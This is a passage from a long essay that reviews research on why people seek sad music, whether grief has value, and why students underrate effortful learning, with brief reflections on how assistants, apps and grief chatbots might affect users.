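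Participants said how far they agreed with a set of statements about what they got out of feeling sad while listening to music. Taruffi and Koelsch then used a statistical method that groups statements whose ratings tend to rise and fall together. It sorted ten of the statements into four kinds of reward:

- imagination, such as imagining that one has the expressive power of the music
- emotion regulation, such as feeling better afterwards
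- empathy, such as sharing the music's sadness as if it belonged to another person
- the absence of "real-life" implications, such as enjoying sadness in a milder and more balanced form than usual

In the largest of these surveys, participants gave the highest ratings to the absence of real-life implications. This category includes statements about savouring the feeling, understanding one's feelings, and being reassured that one can feel deeply, so its high ratings don't clearly support the theories about safety. They also don't show whether people want the sadness itself or a further good, such as understanding it. In addition, participants were rating reasons that the researchers had taken largely from the philosopher Jerrold Levinson, and only 31 participants added their own.

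Many listeners don't report feeling sad when they hear sad music. When listeners picked the emotions it often gave them, 76% chose nostalgia, 58% peacefulness, 52% tenderness and 45% sadness. A hedonist can point out that peacefulness and tenderness are pleasant, and that nostalgia is at least partly so. Many of these listeners may not feel anything unpleasant, which would make Hume's first claim false in their case.

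Self-reports may be unreliable here because people can easily confuse hearing sadness in a song with feeling it. *The pleasures of sad music* (Sachs, Damasio and Habibi, 2015) reviews studies that used other measures. In one, sad music biased people's memory for words and judgements of pictures in much the same way as recalling a sad event from their own lives, although people found the music more pleasant than the recall. Sachs and colleagues conclude that sad music sometimes makes people sad and sometimes gives them pleasure without making them sad.

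Taruffi and Koelsch also asked when people put sad music on. Emotional distress was the most common situation, with 470 mentions, followed by a category that included loneliness and missing someone, with 184. Among the distressed, 51 mentioned grieving for a loss. These listeners had real troubles, so they weren't just enjoying sadness that had no cause in their own lives. Some wanted consolation or a way to let the feeling out, and others wanted music that matched their mood. But 16 people said they listened to sad music only when they were happy, because when they were in a bad mood it made the mood last longer.

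### Compassion as a pleasure

*On the Enjoyment of Sad Music* (Huron and Vuoskoski, 2020) starts from the fact that many people don't like sad music. In a survey of music students, 30 out of 59 agreed that they liked listening to music that made them feel sadness or grief. Huron and Vuoskoski also interviewed taxi drivers from countries including Ethiopia, Pakistan and Vietnam, and 18 of the 31 who gave a clear answer said they liked sad music. Any theory that treats enjoying sadness as part of human nature has to explain why the other 13 drivers didn't like it.

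When someone cries, an onlooker may catch the sadness or may feel compassion, which is a different emotion. Huron and Vuoskoski argue that crying evolved to produce compassion, because this benefits the person crying, and that compassion feels good. Sad music resembles the voice of a grieving person, so it can produce compassion too. The listeners who enjoy it most should therefore be those who feel a lot of compassion, become easily absorbed in imaginary situations, and don't catch much of the distress. Huron and Vuoskoski report that several studies have found roughly this pattern.

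If they are right, hedonism can explain the appeal of sad songs quite easily, because the listener's main emotion was pleasant all along. But the large survey only partly fits the theory. Taruffi and Koelsch found that people who are easily absorbed in imaginary situations liked sad music more. They don't report a link with how readily people feel compassion, though, and people who are easily distressed by others' suffering were slightly more likely to enjoy sad music when already sad. All these links are weak. The largest correlation, between imagination and liking sad music in a sad mood, was 0.16, so it accounts for less than 3% (0.16²) of the differences between people.

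Compassion as an explanation for the appeal of tragedy has an older problem. Compassion normally includes wanting the other person's suffering to end, but Augustine noticed that people at a tragedy want the sorrow to continue.

### Tragic music in the scanner

In *Neural correlates of aesthetic tragedy*, Li and Tsai (2025) looked for signs of the Distancing-Embracing model in the brain. They reanalysed scans taken while 18 adults, who had played an instrument for ten years on average, listened to eight half-minute excerpts from classical works. Four excerpts had tragic themes in a minor key, including the one from Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, and four had joyful themes in a major key.

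The tragic themes produced more activity in the middle temporal gyrus on both sides of the brain, a region that helps people interpret meaning, and in part of the right frontal lobe that helps control negative emotions. The same people had earlier written down what the music made them think of. Of 58 descriptions of tragic themes, 28 involved an outside threat or oppression, such as a storm or a villain, and 36 involved inner turmoil. Of 59 descriptions of joyful themes, none involved a threat and one involved turmoil.

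Li and Tsai see this as support for the model, since their listeners seemed to be making sense of a negative emotion and regulating it. The descriptions show that people find more conflict in tragic music, but the scans are harder to interpret because the same frontal region is also active when people retrieve memories or feel pain. Li and Tsai call their reading tentative because they didn't ask anyone in the scanner whether they were reinterpreting what they felt. They also didn't ask how much people liked each piece, and a listener who found meaning in Beethoven's Fifth might have produced similar scans to one who wanted it to stop.

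### Fans who want a challenge

Powell, Olsen and Thompson (2023), in *Music, Pleasure, and Meaning*, tried to measure the wish for meaning separately from the wish for pleasure. They adapted a questionnaire about films to include some statements about having a good time with music and others about being challenged by it, such as "I like music that challenges my way of seeing the world". On average, the 202 keen music fans who took it agreed about equally with both kinds of statement. The two wishes were almost unrelated (correlation −0.16), so a fan who cared a lot about meaning could care a lot or very little about pleasure.

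In a later study, Powell and colleagues compared fans of music with violent lyrics, which are common in some kinds of metal and rap, with fans of other music. The fans of violent music cared more about being challenged and less about pleasure. This counts against the idea that everyone listens for enjoyment alone, but doesn't disprove it. People may prefer to describe themselves as seeking meaning, and a hedonist can say that these fans enjoy being challenged. The questionnaire also measures what fans are looking for, not whether they find it, which an objective-list theorist would need to know. For example, someone could listen to songs about murder for years, hoping to understand violence, and understand it no better.

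### Unpleasant feelings with a use

People sometimes want unpleasant feelings outside art too. Psychologists call a wish to keep or increase an unpleasant feeling, or to reduce a pleasant one, a contra-hedonic motive. The psychologist Maya Tamir has argued that people often have such motives because they expect the feeling to be useful. For example, a tenant who is about to demand her deposit back from her landlord may want to stay angry until the conversation is over, since she expects to back down if she is in a good mood. She doesn't enjoy the anger and wouldn't want it if she didn't have to confront him.

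*Sad as a Matter of Evidence* (Arens and Stangier, 2020) contrasts this account with a purely hedonic one, in which people only want to feel better and so always try to reduce unpleasant feelings. If feelings can also be useful, people will sometimes put off feeling better until they have the benefit. The paper cites an earlier study in which people explained what they wanted to feel and why. Motives such as wanting to feel good came up in half the cases, which suggests that people often have other reasons.

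A hedonist can explain the tenant's useful anger as a means to happiness, like the pain of a hard climb that ends in a fine view. She wants her money back and presumably expects to be happier with it. Contra-hedonic motives are a bigger problem for developers than for hedonists. If the tenant asked an assistant to help her prepare and it calmed her down, she might well thank it for a pleasant chat but lose her deposit as a result.

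Cases in which the unpleasant feeling leads to no later pleasure are harder for a hedonist to explain. Arens and Stangier also cite research finding that people with low self-esteem were more likely than others to dampen their good moods and less likely to do anything about their sad ones, partly because sad moods felt more familiar.

### When sadness feels like oneself

Arens and Stangier tested whether something similar happens in depression. They compared 50 patients with major depression, from a clinic in Frankfurt, with 50 people who had never had a mood disorder. Each person heard six half-minute clips of music without words (two sad, two happy and two neutral) and chose one to hear in full later. They then rated two possible reasons for their choice: that the music made them feel good, and that it made them feel like themselves.

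| | Depressed | Not depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a sad clip | 51% | 32% |
| Chose a happy clip | 33% | 50% |
| Chose a neutral clip | 16% | 18% |

The clips affected both groups in much the same way, so a weaker reaction to sad music doesn't explain why the depressed patients chose it. Among those who chose it, the patients tended to say it made them feel like themselves, while the others tended to say it made them feel good. The patients also agreed more strongly that sadness can show a person's true self.

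Arens and Stangier explain this by self-verification, the tendency to look for experiences that confirm one's beliefs about oneself, even negative ones. Someone who thinks of herself as a sad person may find sadness reassuring because it fits that belief. Arens and Stangier suspect that this is more harmful than occasionally enjoying a sad song, since a person who needs sadness to feel like herself has a reason to look for it constantly. But they didn't follow anyone over time, so they can't say whether seeking sadness made the depression worse.

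In a study by Yoon and colleagues, however, the depressed participants, all young female students, mostly said that sad music calmed them. Arens and Stangier suggest that it may have calmed them because it confirmed how they saw themselves, without their noticing. That could be true, but like the hedonist's explanation of why Freud refused painkillers, it relies on something hidden that is hard to rule out.

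Neither group wanted to be sad in general. On a scale from 1 to 7, the patients rated their wish to feel sad in daily life at 1.4 and their wish to feel happy at 4.1, while the other group gave ratings of 1.1 and 4.2. A patient can therefore choose Barber's *Adagio for Strings* and still want a much happier life, so anyone who inferred her wishes only from her playlist would misjudge them.

Other evidence links sad music with unhealthy habits. Sachs and colleagues report that people who tend to ruminate, going over the same negative thoughts repeatedly, enjoy sad music more than others. The music may not do them any good. The 16 listeners who avoided sad music when they were unhappy may have noticed that it didn't help them.

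Choosing a sad song is poor evidence of depression, though. Suppose that 10% of an app's users are depressed and that they choose as the people in Frankfurt did. The share of sad-song choosers who are depressed would be

(0.10 × 0.51)/(0.10 × 0.51 + 0.90 × 0.32) = 0.15

About 85% of the people choosing sad songs would not be depressed, so an app that assumed they all were and played them something cheerful would usually be interfering with a harmless pleasure. But if the app learned to play ever sadder music to everyone who chose it, it could harm the other 15%. Since depressed and non-depressed listeners choose the same songs, the app would have to find out how people felt afterwards, or ask them why they chose sad music.

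### Which view the findings favour

Hedonism explains more of these findings than its critics might expect. Many listeners say that sad music leaves them peaceful or makes them feel better, and the people in Frankfurt who weren't depressed mostly chose it because it felt good. If compassion and acknowledgement are pleasant, hedonism can explain their appeal too. Most people who listen to sad songs probably don't do so because they value suffering.

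The depressed patients fit desire theory better, at least as an account of what people seek. They chose sad music more because it felt like them than because it felt good. But they also show why many desire theorists count only considered desires. If the music was helping to keep a patient ill, and she understood this, she might no longer want it. Even while listening, she might say she wished she wanted something else.

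The fans who seek a challenge and the listeners who wanted to understand their feelings are the best evidence for an objective-list theory of well-being. They show that some people care about the goods on philosophers' lists. But no survey of what people choose could show that these goods benefit people who don't care about them.

Very little of the evidence suggests that people want an unpleasant feeling for its own sake. The clearest example is that some people agreed with the statement about savouring sadness, but they may well have found the savouring pleasant.

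### An experiment that could separate the motives

Most of these studies ask people for their reasons, and people may not know them. Researchers could learn more by offering people choices in which sadness, pleasure and understanding vary independently.

Researchers could show a few hundred short films about bereavement to a large group of volunteers and record how sad each film made them, how pleasant their next two days were overall, and how much they learned. To measure learning, the researchers might ask viewers to predict what recently bereaved people would say about their first month, then check the predictions against what bereaved people had actually said. A second group would see these results and choose which film to watch from each of a series of pairs, where the two films differed in only one respect.

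| How the two films differ | Someone who wants pleasure | Someone who wants understanding | Someone who wants sadness itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is sadder | No preference | No preference | Chooses the sadder film |
| One is more pleasant overall | Chooses the more pleasant film | No preference | No preference |
| One teaches more | No preference | Chooses the film that teaches more | No preference |

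Real people would presumably want some of each, and the researchers could estimate how much by giving every film a score:

score = a × sadness + b × pleasure + c × understanding

They would look for the values of a, b and c that best predicted people's choices. If only b were above zero, people would be choosing sad films for the pleasure. If c were high too, some viewers would be giving up pleasure to learn something. Other pairs could include films that left viewers feeling wiser without improving their predictions. Anyone who avoided those films would want real understanding, not just the feeling of it. Depressed volunteers could also take part, with an extra rating for how much each film made viewers feel like themselves.

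The plan would fail if Hume was right that distress and delight are tightly connected, because the sadder films might nearly always be more enjoyable, leaving too few pairs that differed only in sadness. The researchers could then study people who don't enjoy sad films. Such people may be as numerous as the taxi drivers who don't like sad music, and any who chose the sad film anyway would have to be doing so for something other than pleasure.

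## Whether taking grief away would take something of value

Many people in mourning wouldn't want anyone to take their grief away, even though they didn't choose to be bereaved. Their attitude is the hardest case for the view that an experience is worth having only if it satisfies the person who has it. *Finding the Good in Grief* (Cholbi, 2017) quotes the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who thinks that once someone you love has died, it is better for you to be pained by the loss than indifferent to it.

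The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) gives the case against grief in three steps: grief is painful, pain is bad, so grief is bad. If we should avoid what is bad for us, we should avoid grief too. Philosophers who resist this conclusion mostly agree that grief hurts, but they think the pain, or something that comes only with it, can be worth having. How much this disagreement matters depends partly on how much people suffer after a death, and for how long.

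### How people recover

Moller (2007), in *Love and Death*, collects studies suggesting that losing a husband or wife often doesn't devastate people for years, though they tend to expect it would. In one, nearly half of the bereaved spouses didn't show even mild depression. Another compared widowed people with a control group and found that bereavement had a significant effect on depression and other psychological symptoms only at two months. George Bonanno, a leading researcher on grief, calls this common pattern resilience. Resilient people may be shocked and very sad at first, but they soon feel and function much as they did before.

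About 10% of people instead feel dramatically better after the death than before it, perhaps because a long illness or a bad marriage has ended. Many of those who are deeply unhappy several months later were already deeply unhappy before the death, so it may not be the cause. Researchers could discover this only by interviewing people before they were bereaved. Some people never recover. Widowed people face a sharply higher risk of dying, especially soon after the loss. Moller doubts that grief is the main reason, because men whose wives go into hospital with a hip injury face a comparable risk.

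*Grief and Recovery* (Preston-Roedder and Preston-Roedder, 2017) describes a project that followed roughly 1,500 married people for nearly ten years and interviewed those whose spouses died. According to Bonanno, the resilient people among them had marriages much like everyone else's, so their resilience does not seem to mean that they loved their spouses less. Resilient people are also no more likely than others to cope by avoiding or distracting themselves from the loss, and Bonanno says that most of the time they have no hidden grief that will emerge later.

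These findings are limited because Moller's sources are at least twenty years old and mostly concern bereaved spouses, many of them elderly. The woman who lost her mother might react differently. The studies also relied on people's reports of their own feelings, though Moller expects such reports to exaggerate grief, because others think less of mourners who show little of it.

The findings are hard to reconcile with the popular idea that everyone must "work through" grief, if that means a long period of distress before healing. But they don't show that mourners do well by keeping their minds off the dead. Bonanno interviewed Karen, a resilient woman whose daughter Claire died in the attacks of September 11. She often called up memories of Claire at the dinner table or looking after the dogs. A student whose father had died would choose a quiet time, close her door and look through photographs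 of him. Both faced their loss a little at a time, when they felt able to.

So an assistant would be wrong to tell the bereaved woman that she has to cry tonight or suffer for it later. It might still do her a disservice by changing the subject whenever she mentioned her mother.

The same findings are a problem for hedonists who explain grief as an investment in later happiness. If Moller is right that the evidence shows people who feel little distress are no worse off for it, then most mourners probably don't need their pain to feel better in the end. Anyone who thinks mourners are right to value that pain needs another reason to think it worth having.

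For a minority, the distress doesn't fade. In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual listed persistent grief among conditions needing further study, with a threshold of twelve months after the death for adults. In 2022 the manual made prolonged grief disorder a full diagnosis. Critics of such diagnoses, including the psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman, worried that doctors would medicate ordinary mourners and deprive them of a valuable experience. That worry is most reasonable soon after a death. The woman's distress three weeks after her mother's death is a very poor guide to whether she will need treatment.

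### What quick recovery might cost

The view Moller calls the Adaptive Theory holds that the best reaction to a loss is the one that most promotes the survivor's interests. If grief is unpleasant and people can do without it, the theory seems to imply that the best response to a death is little or no grief.

Moller doesn't think resilience shows a lack of love. Resilient widows and widowers often made great sacrifices for their spouses. People also recover quickly from other things they plainly cared about, such as serious injuries or, among academics, being denied tenure. But he thinks we have two reasons to regret our resilience, even if it is good for us overall.

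One concern is how much we matter to each other. A baseball player isn't very important to his team if it does just as well after he leaves. Similarly, if your husband would be cheerful again within months of your death and might soon remarry, you seem to matter less to him than you thought. He may have badly needed a companion, but someone else can apparently fill the role.

Moller's other reason rests on his suggestion that emotions are part of how we perceive value. People with certain emotional disorders do badly at some games of chance because bad outcomes no longer strike them as bad. A widow who has stopped feeling her loss still knows that her husband is dead and that he was a good man, but in Moller's view she can no longer fully take in what she has lost. He compares this resilience to a useful kind of blindness.

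For readers who don't care about being important or having deep insight, Moller imagines the Super-resilient, who would walk through fire for their spouses, but if a spouse dies, they shrug and see what's on television. Most people find this disturbing. Moller argues that if we do, we can't also insist that our own, milder resilience is nothing to regret.

Moller then considers the opposite extreme, the Sub-resilient, who feel a death as keenly after fifty years as after half an hour, never remarry, and think the rest of us shallow. Nobody would want to be like them, so perhaps we are lucky to be at a healthy point in between. He replies that a middle position can still involve a real loss, though not every one does. Courage lies between cowardice and recklessness, and a brave person misses nothing by not being a coward. But we care more about our own children than about strangers, though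 less exclusively than we might, and even someone who thinks this is the best arrangement can regret that strangers get so little of our concern.

Moller's point about blindness is open to doubt. Preston-Roedder and Preston-Roedder argue that brief but intense sadness can give someone a deep and lasting understanding of a loss. A person who recovers from a serious illness may remember for the rest of her life what health is worth. Moller would need to show that a mourner's understanding fades along with her pain. In *Love and Death*, Aaron Smuts grants that the worry about blindness is genuine but thinks what really dismays us is that one day we will no longer care about the person we love.

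### Love without lasting pain

Preston-Roedder and Preston-Roedder don't think a quick recovery has to involve any such failure. They accept that someone else might give a widow as much companionship and security as her husband did. But if the marriage was good, she loved his particular humour and smile, and might find the same traits annoying in another man. She can later love a second husband for his own qualities without having valued the first any less, just as a mother can love a second child.

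They also discuss the fear that recovering means deserting the dead. C. S. Lewis felt "a sort of shame" when his grief for his wife began to lift, and was tempted to see his recovery as a kind of divorce. In Robert Frost's poem "Home Burial", a mother bitterly resents her husband for returning to everyday concerns after their child's death.

Preston-Roedder and Preston-Roedder agree that we should stand by people we love, for example by sharing their projects, being glad or sad for them, and keeping them in our thoughts. They accept that a mourner who suffers for years can stand by the dead in this way. But Karen can do so too. Her happy memories of her daughter, Claire, express her love as well as tears would. She gives Claire as much attention as a more distraught mother might, and differs mainly in which parts of Claire's life she thinks about.

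This is the best reply to the idea that mourners owe the dead their pain. It also fits how we judge whether someone is loving. If the woman visited her mother every week, nursed her patiently and now looks after her mother's sister, it would be unfair to call her unloving for sleeping well in the fourth week. Preston-Roedder and Preston-Roedder add that their arguments mainly concern Western attitudes, since people in many other countries care more about whether a mourner performs the proper rituals than about how long she feels sad.

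Saint-Andre's *Philosophy and Grief* says that most ancient philosophers discouraged grief, including Socrates, the Stoics and the Buddha, though Aristotle and Confucius were exceptions. The Stoics held that only virtue is truly good for anyone. On their view, a daughter may reasonably prefer her mother to live, and should treat her well while she does, but she is mistaken if she thinks she has been truly harmed by her mother's death. Her grief rests on that mistake, so correcting it would free her from grief.

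The Stoic view is attractive because Stoics ask people to show love through conduct, which helps others, instead of through pain, which helps nobody. But it depends on the claim that only virtue is good. Someone who thinks that love or friendship is good in itself will say that the daughter has lost something of great value and that her grief accurately reflects the loss. Preston-Roedder and Preston-Roedder don't need the Stoic claim, because they think that grief is appropriate but needn't last. They set aside people who never grieve, and say that such people may fail to appreciate their loss.

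### Why grief should fade at all

Berislav Marušić's mother died suddenly at 55. He expected the pain to last for the rest of his life, but within a few weeks he was living more or less as before. Marušić (2018), in *Do Reasons Expire?*, finds this puzzling, because four plausible claims seem to conflict:

1. Grief responds to reasons, unlike a fever, which just happens to us.
2. His reason for grieving was that his mother had died.
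3. She is still dead, and her death still matters to him.
4. He isn't wrong to grieve less now.

Marušić calls the need to get on with his life the wrong kind of reason for him to stop grieving. It shows that stopping was good for him, but he had never been grieving because it was good for him. Likewise, it might comfort someone to believe that her mother didn't suffer, but the comfort isn't evidence that the belief is true.

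Time by itself doesn't help either. If you woke from a ten-year coma and learned that your mother had died in the accident that injured you, you wouldn't be relieved to hear how long ago it happened.

Perhaps having grieved is what matters. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes times when she was about to phone her mother with some news and then remembered that her mother had died. Each time, she had to adjust her expectations a little. The bereaved woman who started dialling on Sunday was making the same adjustment. Freud thought of mourning as work through which people gradually detach themselves from the dead, and on this view grief can stop once the work is complete.

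Marušić accepts that mourners go through some such process, but doesn't think it solves his puzzle. Someone weeding a garden removes her reason for weeding and looks forward to finishing, whereas a mourner doesn't bring anyone back by grieving and may dread the day when she no longer minds. While her attention is on the mother she has lost, she sees no reason to stop grieving. If she thinks of herself as healing, she can see why the grief will end, but her attention has moved from her mother to herself. Marušić concludes that we can't combine these two points of view, and that it is somehow all right for grief to end, though we can't say why.

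There may be less to explain than Marušić thinks. A joke can remain funny while everyone in the room has good reason to stop laughing. Similarly, grief could remain a fitting response to a death forever, while a mourner's children, work and health give her good overall reason to feel less of it. This is enough to show that she can accept comfort without denying that her loss is as great as ever, though it won't satisfy Marušić, who wants an explanation that makes sense from within grief.

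### Learning about oneself from grief

In several papers and his book *Grief: A Philosophical Guide* (2021), Cholbi offers a more hopeful account of what grief is for. He begins with Meursault, the main character in Albert Camus's novel *The Stranger*, who doesn't cry at his mother's funeral and starts an affair the next day. Cholbi pities him for missing something valuable.

Cholbi thinks we grieve for people around whom we have built our sense of who we are. They needn't be close to us, which is why fans can grieve for David Bowie. When such a person dies, we have to work out how to carry on. *Regret, Resilience, and the Nature of Grief* (Cholbi, 2018) describes grief as an activity of attending to the relationship and putting it on new terms. A mourner may feel anger, fear and even joy, and she learns something from each about what she cares about. For example, a doctor who followed her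 father into medicine may realise after his death that she had been trying to win his approval. She might then leave the profession, or decide that medicine was the right choice even though she made it for a bad reason.

Cholbi denies that the pain is just something we must endure to gain this self-knowledge. He imagines two siblings who had similar relationships with their father, and says it's far from obvious that the one who hurts less is better off. This case is almost the same as that of the two grieving daughters, and it raises the same doubt about whether the one who hurts less could have loved and understood as much.

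He also compares grief to long-distance running. As a runner he came to welcome some pain, though he didn't enjoy it, because it was part of testing his body. Augustine, mourning a childhood friend, took "delight" only in tears and kept looking for the friend everywhere. But the comparison is imperfect, because a runner's strain is part of what she values, while self-knowledge seems to be a result of grief. If a mourner could learn as much about herself from a long talk with her brother, she would have no reason to prefer the painful way.

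Cholbi's best answer is that the grieving woman's emotions are the evidence. She can't learn from her anger at her father unless she feels it. But she may need to feel it only briefly, so the argument gives her a reason to let herself grieve, though not to grieve for long.

In a review of *Grief*, Millar raises two further problems. Some people cope with a death well but gain no new understanding of themselves, and it seems unfair to say they grieved unsuccessfully. For others, the death shatters their sense of who they are, and the one they rebuild may be less stable. Cholbi allows that a divorce might produce self-knowledge just as well as grief, and that grief may fail to produce it. A man who loses his wife after fifty years, for example, may already know exactly what she meant to him. But then self-knowledge can't explain why so many people think grief in particular is worth having.

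### Being able to grieve

It may be bad to be unable to grieve even if grief itself isn't good. People who can't feel pain are in constant danger of burning themselves, but that doesn't make pain itself good. Meursault seems to have no deep attachment to anyone, and perhaps we pity him for that. Grief could still be purely a bad consequence of love, which any sensible person would accept in order to love.

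Moller's Super-resilient are a better test because they do love people, but they also neglect their dead. Suppose instead that they held funerals, told stories about the dead, kept their promises to them and thought of them fondly every day, but never felt any pain. If that seems fine, then we were disturbed by the neglect. If something still seems missing, it must have to do with the pain.

If a pill took away a mourner's grief, many people would probably feel that something was missing, at least on the first day. Someone who loves her mother very much wants her to be alive, and it's hard to imagine her learning without distress that her mother never will be again. Millar suggests that grief may be partly the process of understanding what one has lost. If so, no pill could remove a mourner's grief without also affecting her understanding of her loss.

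This gives us a good reason not to want a life without grief, but much less reason to think a mourner should grieve more than she already does, or for longer. Neither Moller nor Cholbi recommends that. Their arguments count against an assistant that tried to stop people from taking in a death at all, but not against one that helped the woman to sleep.

### What a chatbot could change

Some companies offer chatbots that imitate a dead person, using messages the person left behind. The woman could use one to keep making her Sunday call. If Cholbi is right that mourners need to put the relationship on new terms, the chatbot might help her say what she never said, or it might let her carry on as though nothing had changed. She could rate the conversations highly in either case. Karen's memories of Claire also comforted her, but they couldn't reply to her and gave her no reason to expect new memories.

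To find out which of these happens, researchers would have to follow an app's users for months and compare them with similar mourners who didn't use it. Without that comparison, resilience makes the results easy to misread. Suppose that 62% of users have little distress six months after a death. If 60% would have recovered as well without the app, it has helped only two people in a hundred.

The comparison would also have to be large. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares who recover without and with the app, then a study with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual standard of statistical significance, needs roughly this many people in each group:

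n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

If a treatment raised the recovery rate among all mourners from 60% to 62%, researchers would need about 9,300 people in each group to detect the benefit. If they studied only people who were still in severe distress after a year, and the treatment raised recovery from 20% to 40%, they would need about 80 in each group. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a benefit is much easier to find among people with prolonged grief than among all mourners, most of whom would recover without treatment.

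Researchers would also have to decide what to measure. The Super-resilient would get a perfect score on a depression questionnaire. To learn whether the woman had lost anything by being comforted, researchers could also ask how often she thinks about her mother, whether she talks about her with other people, and whether she avoids reminders of the death. They should ask the comparison group the same questions, since people who never used a chatbot also think about the dead less often as time passes.

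## Difficult learning and difficult art: ratings at the time and results later

Education is a good place to find out whether people undervalue hard experiences while they are having them, because researchers can ask students to rate a class, test them on the material, and see whether the ratings match the results. No exam can measure what grief was worth to a mourner. Art is also harder to study this way, because nobody has agreed on a test of what a reader gets from a demanding poem.

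### Learning more and feeling worse about it

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of teaching introductory physics at Harvard. In the passive version, an experienced and highly rated lecturer explained the material and solved problems on the board. In the active version, students tried the problems in small groups before the instructor went over them. Both versions used the same content and handouts. The researchers randomly assigned students to one version for the first class and switched them to the other for the second.

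After each class, the students filled in a survey and took a short multiple-choice test. They scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active class, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 68th percentile, but rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning* adds that they enjoyed the lectures more and were more likely to wish that all their physics courses were taught that way. A university that rewarded instructors for these ratings, as developers reward a chatbot, would have pushed them towards lecturing, even though students learned less from it.

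In *Are students learning as much as they think they are?*, Deslauriers and McCarty compare the students to patients, who want a treatment that cures them, not one that only makes them feel cured. The comparison works for students who came to learn physics, but someone who took the course only because her degree required it might reasonably prefer an easy class.

A smooth lecture can mislead students about how much they have learned, even when it doesn't harm their learning. The Psychonomic Society's *Avoiding illusions of learning* describes a 2023 experiment by Northern and colleagues in which students watched either a fluent or a halting version of the same lecture. Those who saw the fluent version thought they had learned more and rated the instructor as more effective, but the two groups did about equally well on the test.

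Students don't always underrate active classes. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* reports a similar randomised trial in which medical students enjoyed the active session more and felt they learned more in it. The researchers suggest that people who already have a degree and a year of medical school may be better judges of their own learning. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in lecture-based classes. Despite this gap, most students in both kinds of class were satisfied.

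Experience within a single course may also help. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *College students think they learn less with an effective teaching method* notes that students can discover the benefits of active classes over a semester, though they may learn less in the first weeks because the method puts them off. A student's rating of an unfamiliar method may therefore deserve less trust at the start of the semester than at the end.

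### What happens in the next course

A test taken right after class might be a poor guide to lasting knowledge. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, followed more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy into later courses. The Academy suits this kind of research unusually well because it assigns students to professors at random, gives everyone in a course the same exam, and requires them all to take the follow-on courses. A popular professor therefore can't attract the best students or inflate grades with an easy exam, and weak students can't avoid the next course.

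Carrell and West estimated how much each professor added to students' results, roughly by splitting a score into parts:

score = effect of the first professor + effect of the student's background + chance

They did this once with scores in the professor's own course and again with scores in the follow-on courses, which other people usually taught. Professors who raised scores in their own course tended to get better evaluations, but on average their students did worse in the follow-on courses. In mathematics and science, less experienced professors without doctorates raised scores more in their own courses, while senior professors raised them more in the follow-on courses. The differences between professors were small. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised a student's score in the first course by about 0.05 standard deviations.

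Carrell and West found that the evaluations predicted students' grades in the current course, which matter to them, but were poor predictors of grades in later courses. Perhaps the popular professors taught closely to the exam, or perhaps students with a less helpful professor had to learn how to study by themselves. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they don't show that the less popular classes were harder.

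Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014) found a similar pattern at Bocconi University in Milan, where professors whose students did well later tended to get lower ratings. The ratings matched estimated teaching quality more closely in classes with more high-ability students, which fits the result from the medical school.

### Desirable difficulties

In the 1990s the psychologist Robert Bjork began using the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice slower and more error-prone but help people remember more later. Examples include spreading study over several days, mixing different kinds of problem, and trying to recall a text instead of rereading it.

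Roediger and Karpicke (2006) tested the last of these in *Test-Enhanced Learning*. Students read a short passage and then either read it again or wrote down as much as they could remember, without being told what they had got wrong. Separate groups took a final test five minutes, two days or a week later.

| Time until the final test | Recalled after reading twice | Recalled after reading once and writing it down |
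|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81% | 75% |
| 2 days | 54% | 68% |
| 1 week | 42% | 56% |

Rereading led to better recall after five minutes, so a student who judged the two methods by how well she knew the passage at the end of the session would have picked the less effective one for an exam the next week. In a second experiment, the students who had only reread the passage were the most confident that they would remember it in a week, but they remembered the least.

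Pan and Rickard (2018), in *Transfer of Test-Enhanced Learning*, pooled 122 experiments with 10,382 participants to see whether practising recall also helps people use what they know in new ways. On average it did, by about 0.4 standard deviations, though it helped little with material that people had seen but hadn't practised recalling.

According to *Perceiving effort as poor learning* (Kirk-Johnson and colleagues, 2019), students avoid methods like this and choose easier ones because they mistake the extra mental effort for a sign that the method isn't working. Bjork, Dunlosky and Kornell (2012) conclude from a review of the research that neither everyday experience nor standard teaching practice reliably corrects this error. Bjork and Yan (2014) think the error matters more as people increasingly study outside classrooms and have to decide for themselves what and how to study.

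People tend to praise what they have suffered for, which could inflate a student's later opinion of a gruelling course. Exams are useful evidence here partly because this tendency won't improve her memory of what the course taught.

### Difficulty that does no good

A difficulty is desirable in Bjork's sense only if it makes learners do something that helps them remember or understand, and only if they can cope with it. Making teaching harder therefore doesn't always improve it. A lecturer who mumbles or a textbook that never defines its terms is difficult to follow, but that difficulty doesn't help students learn.

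Difficulty doesn't always help people learn. The designers of the font Sans Forgetica left gaps in the letters, hoping that the extra effort of reading would improve memory. In *Disfluent difficulties are not desirable difficulties*, Taylor and colleagues (2020) reported that people found the font harder to read but didn't remember more of what they read. Beginners also often learn more from studying a worked solution than from struggling with a problem they have no idea how to start, so a beginner who complains that a class was too hard may be right.

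Effort has a cost even when it works. David, Vassena and Bijleveld (2024) combined 170 studies in *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* and found that the more mental effort a task took, the more unpleasant people found it, in many countries and kinds of work. So a student who gives the active class a lower mark for enjoyment is reporting something true. Her mistake, if she makes one, is in thinking that she learned less. (Bradford, who considers difficulty part of what makes an achievement valuable, might prefer the active class even if the test scores were equal.)

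### When the assistant supplies the answer

An AI assistant can remove difficulty almost completely. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 Americans for three experiments on what happens after people use one. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar that already contained each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer by typing one word. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried the same three further problems alone. They could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they got right.

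The people who had used the assistant did better while they had it and worse after they lost it. The same happened in the third experiment, which used reading questions like those on American college entrance tests.

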